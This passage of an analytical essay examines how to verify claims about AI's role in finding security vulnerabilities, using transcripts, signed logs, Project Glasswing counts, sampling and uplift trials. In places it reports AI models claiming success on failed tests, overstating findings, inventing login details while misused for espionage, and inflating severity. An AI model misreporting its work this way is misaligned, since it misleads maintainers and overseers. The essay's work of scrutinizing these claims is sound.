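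Small interventions can matter more than they seem to. A person who types "continue" gives the agent no technical information, but has judged that this run is worth more money and that others are not. A person who rejects a false lead keeps the agent from building on it. If an engineer watches ten runs and keeps restarting the most promising one, much of the final success may be due to the engineer's judgment. The log should therefore include the runs that people abandoned and why they abandoned them.

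Keeping such a log takes some discipline, but software can do most of the recording. The scaffold can save every message a person sends and prompt them to give a one-line reason for it. A log filled in from memory a month later would be much less reliable, especially once everyone knows which hint mattered.

Mathematicians have faced the same problem. In February 2026, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of autonomy in their paper on the mathematics agent Aletheia. The scale's three levels are mainly human work with some AI help, collaboration, and essentially autonomous AI work. The researchers also proposed human-AI interaction cards, which set out the important exchanges between people and the model that led to a result.

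For a security campaign, a level for each stage of the work would be better than a single level overall. A single level is easy to quote and would prevent the worst exaggerations, but it would hide too much. The Pixlark agent noticed the flaw almost alone but needed help to reach it, and the label "collaboration" blurs that difference. An interaction card is closer to an intervention log, but it is a selection, usually written after the result is known. It would be better to provide a short card for readers and a complete log for checkers.

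A card for security research also needs entries that a mathematics card might omit. Mathematicians often give an AI a problem that somebody else has already stated, so its source is known. Bug hunters choose among thousands of programs, and choosing well is a large part of the skill. They may also test the exploit on real machines and negotiate with maintainers, and their conversation with the model won't show that work.

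### What a transcript proves

A transcript is better evidence than an intervention log, which is the team's own account, because it shows the order of events. If the agent names a faulty function at 14:05 and no earlier message or file mentions it, the agent probably noticed it during that run. A transcript also includes the tool's output, which can show that a test crashed the program. The model's description of that output is not enough, because models sometimes report success when a test has failed.

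A transcript covers only one run. A firm that publishes one flawless transcript may have another forty in which the agent got nowhere, or in which an engineer worked out the answer and then put it into the final prompt. Readers can't detect those runs from the published transcript. If the firm also had to list every run, with start and stop times and a reason for any missing transcript, it would at least have to make a false statement to hide them.

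A transcript is usually a text file, so anyone who has it can delete a hint or change a timestamp. Honest editing can also mislead. Firms have good reasons to remove passwords and attack details, but a reader can't tell whether a blacked-out message contained a customer's name or the location of the bug. Each cut should at least carry a label giving the type and length of the removed text.

The model's reasoning may be missing too. Several AI companies, including OpenAI, show users only a summary of a reasoning model's working. The summary can leave out a false start, or the fact that the model recognized a flaw from its training data. Even the full text may not explain an answer, because models don't always write down what led them to it. A transcript is much better evidence of what a model did than of why it did it. That is often enough for a contribution claim, which usually depends more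 on who first named the vulnerable function than on the model's reasoning.

Work done outside the log is the hardest to record. An engineer might read the code, suspect a bug and ask the agent to "take a careful look at color handling". The transcript would show only a mild hint, and the agent would appear to have done the rest. The transcript would also miss a colleague's phone call, a second AI model in another window and a fuzzer on another machine. No recording system can capture what people already know, so the team has to state it, ideally before the run starts.

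### Timestamps, signed logs and provider records

Timestamps can make some of these gaps harder to exploit. An outside service signs a short fingerprint of the transcript together with the current time. If the team changes the file later, the fingerprint no longer matches. The service never needs to see the transcript, so teams can use this method during an embargo. Readers have to trust the service's clock and its protection of its signing key. A timestamp also proves only that the file existed by that time, so a team could edit a transcript on Sunday and have it stamped on Monday.

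Signing a log makes it harder to alter undetected. The scaffold signs each entry as it records it and includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, so later removing or rewriting an entry breaks the chain. This works well against an employee who doesn't control the signing key, but less well against the firm, which does and could produce a clean-looking chain from a second run. Sending each fingerprint to an outside service during the run would make that harder, because the firm would have to stage the second run in real time. Readers would still have to trust that the scaffold logged everything.

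The model's provider may hold a separate record. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can see the prompts, answers and times, so it could confirm that an account started 41 runs rather than one. This is the best check for unreported runs, because the team making the claim can't change the provider's records. But the provider would not see work done with another company's model or on a whiteboard, and it would see only the local tool activity that the scaffold sent back. If the team ran the model on the team's own machines, there would be no provider record.

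Providers also delete records after a while, and some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps none. A team that wants confirmation later should arrange, before it begins, for the records to be kept. The provider also has an interest in claims that advertise its model, as OpenAI did in the PHP case. Its statement is still valuable, especially if it gives simple facts such as the number of runs and the model version, but its opinion on how impressive the model was deserves less weight.

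For most claims, a complete list of runs and a signed log would probably be enough. The more demanding measures make sense when somebody will act on the claim, for example by changing a model's risk rating.

### Claims about someone else's AI use

Everything so far depends on people being willing to describe the work they did, and often they aren't. In the *coding-assistants* discussion, a kernel developer pointed out that contributors can deny having used AI, and that even many signs of AI use in a patch aren't definite proof. The problem is worse with attackers, because they have good reason to hide how they work.

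On May 11, 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported what it called the first real case of someone using a language model to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw. The exploit, a Python script, got around two-factor authentication in a web administration tool. Daily Security Review's *Google GTIG Documents First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* lists three clues in the code: tutorial-like explanatory comments, a severity score that no official body had assigned, and a tidy textbook structure.

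The invented score is the strongest of these clues, because a human attacker has little reason to rate a secret flaw in a private script. The tidy structure is the weakest, because careful programmers also write that way and formatting software can impose it. Together, the clues make it likely that a model wrote at least part of the script, but they are much weaker evidence about who found the flaw. An attacker who found it by hand and then asked a chatbot to write the code would have left the same clues, as would one who asked a chatbot to tidy up a finished script.

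Attackers can also easily change their style, for example by deleting the tutorial comments after reading about them, so stylistic evidence will miss careful users. Counts based on it would underestimate AI use among the most skilled groups. Google ruled out its own model, Gemini, but could not identify the model the attacker had used. Other providers might have been able to search their records for the script, though not if the attacker had run an open model privately.

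Anthropic had such records when it published its November 2025 report on an espionage campaign. It said it had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about thirty organizations and broke into a few of them. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

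A provider's logs are much stronger evidence of the AI's role than the style of a script. Anthropic could see the attackers' requests and Claude's responses, so it could tell which steps the model took and when a person gave an instruction. It could not see what the attackers did without Claude. Confirming that a break-in worked also requires evidence from the victim, because the model's reports may be wrong. Anthropic wrote that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work.

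The percentage is also hard to interpret, since Anthropic didn't explain how it counted. If it counted commands, scanning a network would add thousands to the total, while a human decision to steal a database would add one. The four to six decisions could then be a tiny share of the activity and still determine the outcome. A list of those decisions, even with the victims' names removed, would have been more informative than the percentage.

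Several security researchers criticized the report for giving outsiders too little to check. It included no transcripts and no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders could look for in their own systems. Anthropic also had to correct its first announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Some critics suspected the report was marketing, because it made Claude look powerful and ended by recommending AI for defense.

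The criticism of the evidence is fair, but it doesn't show that the report was wrong. Anthropic had reasons to withhold details that could identify victims or help other attackers, and it is unlikely to have invented a campaign in which criminals got past its own safeguards. The campaign's existence is therefore well supported, and the broad claim that Claude did most of the routine work is plausible, but the figure of 80 to 90% is one company's unexplained estimate. Anthropic could have strengthened all three claims by letting an outside investigator compare a sample of its logs with the victims' records.

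Anyone making a claim about attackers should state what kind of evidence supports it. A careful claim about the script that Google found would be: "A language model probably wrote at least part of this exploit. We don't know which model it was, or whether a person or an AI found the flaw."

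## Counting findings, failures and false alarms

Companies that use AI to scan many programs usually announce a total. Suppose that two firms each announce 50 confirmed vulnerabilities. The first started with 60 candidate findings from three programs, and the second with 5,000 from 2,000 programs. Maintainers who received the second firm's raw candidates would have to read 100 reports for each real flaw, and a customer who ran its tool on a single program would probably find none. The total doesn't show these differences because it lacks a denominator, such as the number of candidates or programs scanned.

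### A flow diagram for a campaign

CONSORT's flow diagram for drug trials is easy to adapt to a security campaign. It would begin with the targets the team tried and the runs it started, and end with the flaws that maintainers accepted and patched. At each stage, the team would state how many findings went no further, and why.

Anthropic has published enough figures to fill in much of such a diagram. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. The table covers only Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects.

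| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects scanned | More than 1,000 | Not stated |
| Runs started | Not stated | Not stated |
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Duplicates removed before checking | Not stated | Not stated |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after that check | 467 | 1,862 |
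| Reported to maintainers without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Maintainers accepted the finding as a vulnerability | Not stated | Not stated |
| Maintainers patched it | 97 | 629 |
| Users installed the patch | Not stated | Not stated |

The May figures come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) put online that day, except for the number of projects, which comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A day later, Coopersmith (2026) copied the main totals to a public mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so there is an outside record of them. The November figures come from the dashboard's November 2 version (Anthropic, 2026). The May version covered only Mythos Preview, but the November version also covers other Claude models, so the growth in candidates doesn't measure any one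 model's progress.

Six outside security firms check some candidates and write reports for maintainers on those they confirm. Anthropic sends other candidates straight to the maintainers, sometimes because they asked for unchecked findings. By November, 63% of all reports had gone out without this check. A patch can follow either kind of report, so dividing the 629 patches by the 6,009 confirmed findings gives a meaningless rate. Dividing them by all 5,087 reports gives 12%, up from 6% in May. That is a fair measure of progress so far, although maintainers have had little time to act on the newest reports.

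One row near the end is blank because of the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic counts a report as acknowledged when the maintainer responds, even with a rejection. Its "true positives" include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The 733 security advisories and CVE records that Anthropic lists for November can't fill the row either, because they don't match findings one to one. One FreeBSD finding has two CVE records, and three advisories for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP cover the same three findings.

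Reports should list two kinds of duplicates on separate lines. Repeats within the campaign inflate the count. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, partly because many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings. Flaws that outsiders found independently are real, but the campaign added less by finding them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 findings that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes such rediscovery as increasingly common and gives this as a reason to cut the company's usual 90-day disclosure window to 30 days for serious flaws.

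Reporting a rounded count for a stage can be almost as uninformative as reporting none. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced "thousands" of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The checking spared the maintainers a lot of work, but the share of findings that became reports is unclear. It was about 5% if "thousands" means 2,000 and about 1% if it means 9,000.

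### Comparisons between mismatched numbers

Both admirers and critics of Glasswing have compared numbers from separate counts. Anthropic's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws in their own software. Anthropic separately scanned 1,000 open-source projects, and 97 of the flaws from that scan had patches. The summary at the top of The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* merges the two counts, giving more than 10,000 flaws across 1,000 open-source projects, of which only 97 had patches.

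Counts can also mislead when they are reported without a date. On October 6, *Claude нашёл 23000 потенциальных уязвимостей. Люди успели проверить меньше 2000* (Antipov, 2026) reported that people had checked fewer than 2,000 of 23,000 candidates. The article dates these figures to May 22, but its headline doesn't. On October 8, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the totals at more than 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviewed. Anyone who read only the headline would have thought that people had checked less than a third of the true number.

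VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 candidate findings with "just 217 fixes" and calls the result "a staggering failure". Most of those candidates never reached a maintainer, so maintainers had no chance to fix them. The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, whereas the dashboard gives 629 patches for the same day. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but VulnCheck has traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, so 217 is probably too low. VulnCheck's choice of denominator also makes the duplicate rate look lower. The ledger's 1,654 duplicates are 4.4% of all candidates, but 22.5% of the 7,349 findings in the ledger, the only ones for which Anthropic labels duplicates.

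The rise in the confirmed share from May to November is also hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by August 26 the firms had checked 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576, leaving 432 unconfirmed. By November they had checked 1,368 more, yet the number unconfirmed had fallen to 367. Somebody must have reversed earlier verdicts or removed findings from the count. The increase from 91.4% in August to 94.2% in November may therefore reflect bookkeeping as much as better findings. A dated note of the changes would let readers tell.

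In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but most of the blanks in the table could be filled with just a total, and attackers would learn nothing useful from the number of runs.

### Estimating the valid share from a sample

In November, the outside firms had not checked 31,590 of the candidates. Checking them all could take years, but a random sample would show roughly how many are valid.

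Suppose a team checks 400 candidates drawn at random from 23,000 and finds that 240 are valid. The valid share is 240/400, or 60%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 4.8 percentage points. The team can therefore estimate that 13,800 of the 23,000 are valid, give or take about 1,100. If many teams repeated this procedure, about 95% of their ranges would contain the true number. Halving the margin would take four times as many checks.

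The 13,800 figure counts valid candidates, some of which may describe the same flaw. Suppose every candidate in the list had one duplicate. A random sample of 400 would contain only three or four matching pairs, so the team could easily conclude that duplicates were rare even though half the list was redundant. To avoid this, the team has to compare each sampled candidate with the whole list.

The formula fails if the team first checks the findings most likely to be valid. In another invented example, 3,000 of the 23,000 candidates come with a test file that crashes the program, and 95% of those candidates are valid. Of the other 20,000, 40% are valid. The true total is 2,850 + 8,000 = 10,850. A team that checks 2,000 candidates, all with a crash, will find about 1,900 valid. If it applies that 95% to the whole list, it will announce 21,850 valid findings, about twice the true number. The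 formula would give a margin of only one percentage point, because it accounts for random sampling error but not for biased selection.

Anthropic gives priority to checking findings rated high or critical, so the checked findings are not a random sample and the 94.2% figure can't be applied to the rest. Curl's maintainers confirmed five of the 45 findings they received, which suggests that the unchecked findings may be worse. But curl is a single, heavily audited project with strict rules, so it isn't a representative sample either.

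In May, Anthropic projected "nearly 3,900" serious flaws among the 6,202 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. The firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of these findings and agreed that 1,094 of them, or 62.4%, were valid and high or critical. Anthropic applied this share to all 6,202 without explaining how the 1,752 were chosen. If none of the other 4,450 held up, the total would be 1,094. If 30% did, it would be about 2,400, and if all did, it would be 5,544. Checking a random 400 of the 4,450 would have been enough to estimate the share that held up to within five percentage points, and would have taken less than a quarter of the checking already done.

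Random checks needn't delay urgent repairs. A team can spend most of its time on the findings that look most dangerous, set aside a few hours a week for randomly chosen ones, and publish the two sets of results separately.

### Heelan's test of o3

Checking candidates reveals false alarms but not the flaws the AI missed. To measure misses, researchers can run a model many times on code with a known flaw. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes an early test of this kind. Heelan had already found a use-after-free flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using memory it has released. He gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of code and no tools, and ran the same request 100 times.

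The model found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan counted another 28 reports as false alarms. These figures add up to 102, and he doesn't explain the extra two. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan called the newer model's result a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but a gap between 8 and 3 could easily be luck.

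From these rates, readers can work out that the reports would contain 3.5 false alarms for each hit, and that ten runs would find the flaw at least once with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. Heelan also disclosed the hints he gave, which probably raised the hit rate. He told the model to look for use-after-free flaws and included just enough layers of code to cover the one he knew about.

Heelan then repeated the test with about 12,000 lines of code, and o3 found the known flaw in 1 of 100 runs. In the output from the other runs, he noticed a report of a similar flaw he hadn't known about, which is the one in his title. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. Without that ratio, readers of the CVE record might think o3 had simply read the code and spotted the problem.

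Models have improved since then. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, the share that language models found rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic. Current agents can also build the software and test a suspected vulnerability before reporting it, whereas Heelan's o3 could only read the code. Heelan expected this to matter, and told a reader that even 99% nonsense would be tolerable if some mechanism could filter it out.

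Reporting has not improved as much. For its open-source scans, Anthropic publishes the share of checked findings that were valid, but not how many runs produced them or how often Claude missed known flaws in the same code. Heelan, working alone, published his hits, misses and false alarms. A company could do the same by including in each campaign some programs with flaws that became public after the model's training data ends.

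### Severity inflation and invented preconditions

A flaw can be real but much less serious than the AI's rating suggests. Garrity, who writes for VulnCheck, looked at the Glasswing findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a mismatch in 14 of 27 findings, with Claude's rating too high in 13 and too low in one.

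Agreement appears much closer in the November dashboard, where Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. Most of these matches were findings that both rated high. Of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms kept only 170, or 56%, at that level.

The way findings were selected probably raises the agreement further. In May, the assessors gave a high or critical rating to 69% of the valid findings that Claude had rated high or critical. The figure is 96% in the November comparison, but that comparison includes only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic reports severe findings first, so the ledger is less likely to include a finding that the firms downgraded. Claude's ratings may also have become more accurate, but these figures can't separate the two explanations.

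Projects rate severity by different rules, some stricter than others, so a maintainer's rating isn't definitive. A good report would give the AI's, the outside checker's and the maintainer's ratings for the same findings. Its headline should count a flaw as critical only if a person rated it critical.

Ratings are badly wrong when an attack depends on conditions that an attacker couldn't bring about. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, by an open-source maintainer, gives several examples. In one report, an attacker could run code on a server by forging signed cookies, but only after somebody had leaked the secret signing key. In another, the test program triggered an error by calling an internal function directly, which bypassed the checks that normally protect it. The test does produce the error, so a campaign that counts every reproduced finding would count this one.

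The maintainer has seen this most often when people ask an AI to find vulnerabilities in software with no obvious ones. If this pattern holds, the problem may get worse as the easy flaws disappear. The remedy is to ask for the whole attack under realistic conditions, and to reassess its severity without counting any earlier breach it assumes. The maintainer allows for exceptions, such as a bug that makes another common bug far more harmful.

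The flow diagram should therefore count confirmed findings on two lines, one for those whose behavior somebody reproduced and one for those whose behavior somebody judged an attacker could cause in normal use. The 36 ordinary bugs in Anthropic's message to curl would belong only on the first line, assuming somebody reproduced each one. The team should also give the reasons for rejection, because a campaign that mostly finds harmless bugs is far more useful to maintainers than one that mostly reports bugs that don't exist.

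### Preregistering a campaign

Even with a complete flow diagram, a team can decide afterwards when its campaign began. A firm that failed on thirty programs and then did well on ten could call the thirty "tool development" and report only the ten. Preregistration makes this harder because the team records a dated plan before the first run, as medical researchers do before a trial.

The table shows a plan that the invented firm from the Pixlark example might write for a wider campaign.

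| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Targets | The 20 most downloaded image libraries on a stated date |
| Budget | Five runs per library at up to $200 each, and 80 hours of people's time |
| Stopping rule | Finish all 100 runs, whether or not a flaw turns up early |
| Success | A crafted image runs an attacker's code in the library's default build, and an outsider reproduces this |
| Failure | Fewer than two libraries have such a flaw |

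The stopping rule can greatly affect the reported success rate. Suppose each run has an 8% chance of success, as in Heelan's smaller test, and many teams each stop at their first success. A few will succeed at once and report a rate of 100%, while others will need thirty runs. The average reported rate will be about 22%, nearly three times the true figure. Stopping at the first success is a sensible way to save money, but readers need to know about it to interpret the result.

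If the list of targets would help attackers, the firm can keep the plan secret and publish only its fingerprint, called a hash commitment. It can still announce that the plan covers 20 libraries and 100 runs. Anthropic's ledger already uses hash commitments, but for findings rather than plans, so they can't show how many programs Claude searched without success. A firm could publish hashes of ten plans and reveal only the one that worked, so it should number its plans publicly and eventually reveal them all.

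Bug hunters can plan exploratory work in advance, because a plan can allow detours, as CONSORT does, and fix only the budget, the definition of success and the rules for counting. The team then reports the results of any detour separately. Heelan, for example, found his new flaw while testing for a different one. His result of one in 100 for the original flaw is a usable hit rate because he had chosen that flaw and the number of runs in advance. The new flaw was valuable, but finding it doesn't give a rate for finding unknown flaws, because nobody knows how many others the model missed.

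A team that doesn't know what will work can first experiment freely on one group of programs, then freeze its prompts and scaffold and run them on new programs drawn at random from the same list. The success rate on the new programs is the one to quote to customers, since the team could not adjust its methods to those programs.

The objection to preregistration is strongest for single discoveries. A researcher who announces one flaw, and claims nothing about how fast or how often the AI finds flaws, has little to gain from a formal plan. A short list of the failed attempts is enough. A company that scans a thousand projects has a weaker excuse, because it has already approved a budget and a list of targets. Preregistering the campaign would mostly mean dating those documents and adding a definition of success.

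## Choosing a baseline for what would have happened without the AI

Even a team that counts every run and false alarm can't directly observe what it would have found without the AI, because the same people can't search the same code for the first time twice. The team has to estimate this from a baseline, and its choice affects how large the uplift looks. If an AI finds ten flaws in a library, the uplift looks large compared with an intern who found none, but small compared with a fuzzer that finds nine of the ten overnight.

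### Six baselines and what each can answer

| Baseline | Question it answers | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | Does the AI help people like these? | The unaided people may be less skilled, or out of practice at working without AI |
| The same person before | Has this person's output changed? | The person has also gained experience and may have moved to easier targets |
| Fuzzers and static analysis | Does the AI find what existing tools miss? | Someone may run the tools briefly, or on code they have already cleaned |
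| An older or smaller model in the same scaffold | Does the new model matter? | The scaffold may suit one model better, and both may far outdo no AI |
| The past rate of discovery | Are more flaws coming to light? | Spending, attention and reporting habits change too |
| Independent rediscovery | Would somebody else soon have found it? | The other finders may have used the same AI |

Static analysis tools check code for known patterns of error without running it. These tools and fuzzers are easy to run as baselines, but the result depends heavily on the target's history. If a project has run a fuzzer for years, its maintainers have already fixed most of what that fuzzer can find, so a new run will find little and the AI's contribution will look large. On code that nobody has fuzzed, the same AI might add almost nothing to what the fuzzer finds.

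Comparing people with their own past work removes differences in talent, but people can't be fairly retested on a flaw they have already solved. A crossover design avoids this problem by giving each person different flaws to work on with and without the AI. In the patching experiment in *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), each participant repaired two programs by hand and two with a language model, and the programs that one group repaired by hand were the ones the other group repaired with the model. Hidden tests at the end caught repairs that only appeared to work.

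Comparisons between two groups can leave out the AI working alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and AI alone. Without results for AI alone, readers can't tell whether the novices with AI contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answers.

### Perceived and measured speed

The best-known warning against guessing at the baseline is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could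 use AI. Because the tasks were fixed before this assignment, nobody could steer the easy ones to the AI group.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, forecasting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

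The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks on the AI side happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. Correcting for this reduced the difference to 19%. Without forecasts recorded in advance, there would have been no good way to make the correction.

The slowdown itself is weak evidence about security research today. The tools date from early 2025, the programmers knew their code unusually well, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings. The gap between the programmers' estimates and the measured effect is more worrying, because these were skilled people judging their own recent work. A researcher who says that AI saved a month is making the same kind of guess, usually about one project and without having recorded a forecast beforehand.

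METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, using 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but the no-AI comparison became less reliable. For ten developers from the first study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more). But between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but can't say by how much.

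Security researchers who gain the most from AI would probably be the least willing to join a group that works without it, so a trial that relies on volunteers will tend to miss the largest effects.

Surveys avoid that problem, but they again rely on workers' own estimates of AI's effect, which can be too high. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

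Speedup can differ from the gain in value even when nobody exaggerates. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The same work would now take six hours, a gain of 33%. But with AI, the engineer fills the day with four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken 12 hours without it, a gain of 50%. Under simple assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two. When AI makes some tasks much faster, people take on work that wasn't worth doing before, and the gap can become huge.

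When people say "This would have taken us months," they are usually talking about work they would not have done without the AI. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that recent models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. If the estimate of a year is right, that is more than 17 times as fast. But the company would probably not have paid for all that testing at the old price, so the gain in value is likely to be smaller than the speedup.

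### Two trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of trial that an uplift claim would ideally rest on. The researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks modeled on producing a virus. The researchers preregistered the main outcome, kept the people judging success unaware of who had AI, and published a CONSORT flow diagram.

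The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial didn't show that AI made no difference. With nine successes in total, it could have detected only a very large effect.

Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They labeled this analysis post hoc, meaning they chose it after seeing the data. On growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. A company could have based a press release on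 that last comparison. Because the study had a registered outcome, readers could see that the comparison was one of several and that it left out 25 people who had dropped out or missed too many sessions.

The control group's internet access is also worth copying. Real novices can search the web and watch videos, so a control group with no resources would have inflated the measured uplift. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became surer that it would have helped, so asking the control group to estimate the uplift would also have given a poor answer.

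The nearest equivalent in cybersecurity is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) for the UK AI Security Institute. The study gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, and half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

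Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not significant either. Because the figure covers only people who finished, the AI group can look slower even when everyone in it has gained, if AI enables weaker participants to finish, but slowly. Half of the participants with AI also encountered refusals, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards. The models in the biology trial ran without safety classifiers, which makes the two results harder to compare.

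The cyber estimate was soon out of date. Aguirre and colleagues published it on May 28, 2026, and four weeks later RAND reported that Claude Code, an agent that can run programs itself, had solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had up to eight hours and used AI as a chatbot.

This retest had no control group, but it didn't need a new one for the harder challenges, because the trial had already shown that unaided people almost never solved them. The retest is weaker evidence about novices, because RAND's researchers ran the agent. Their prompts contained no real security knowledge, but someone still had to install the software and restart it when it hung. The targets also had no defenders.

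### A trial of penetration testers

A later trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found much larger effects. It matched 40 penetration testers in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one tester in each pair access to Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network. Testers with AI reported 15.3 valid findings on average, compared with 5.6 for those without. The tester with AI found more in 18 of the 20 pairs, though a tester without AI had the highest score overall.

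Testers with AI averaged 2.7 times as many findings as testers without it, but many of the aided testers found the same things. The group with AI had 104 distinct findings and the other group had 62, a ratio of 1.7. A client who hires one tester should care about the 2.7 ratio, and a client who can hire twenty should care more about the 1.7 ratio.

The overlap between the groups also provides a baseline for rediscovery. Testers without AI also found 46 (44%) of the 104 issues found by testers with AI. They found another 16 that the testers with AI did not, including ten rated high and one rated critical. So AI added many findings, but it didn't simply replace unaided testing.

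Yu and colleagues also let the same AI attack the network alone. It made 22 findings, more than the average tester with AI, but never got past the outer part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI got past it, compared with three of the 20 without. A count of findings alone would miss this difference and suggest that the testers hindered the AI. The agent ran only once, so another run might have gone further.

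Testers with AI found more, but they also made more mistakes. They made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted scope, compared with eight by testers without AI. Four people made most of these attempts, but 15 of the 20 testers with AI went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without. On a real job, that could mean attacking a stranger's computer. A trial that counted only findings would not have recorded these mistakes.

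The main weakness is that all 40 testers worked on the same network, so the study provides a fair amount of evidence about how people differ but very little about how networks do. The unaided testers may also have been out of practice at working without AI. In a separate survey of 167 people with penetration testing experience, Yu and colleagues found that 95% had used language models for such work in the past year.

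Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, had far more data but a weaker comparison. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the company compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams did better with AI and less skilled ones did worse, roughly the reverse of the pattern in RAND's trial. Both results may be right, since agents and chatbots suit different users. But nobody randomly assigned teams to use AI, so the inexperienced teams that chose it may have been weaker to begin with than those that didn't.

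### A worked example with forty projects

To learn how AI performs across many programs, researchers would have to randomly choose which programs are tested with it. Suppose a security firm randomly splits 40 open-source projects into two groups of 20. Its engineers spend the same number of hours on each project, using AI in only one group. Outside reviewers who don't know which group a report came from confirm 18 vulnerabilities in the AI group and 9 in the other.

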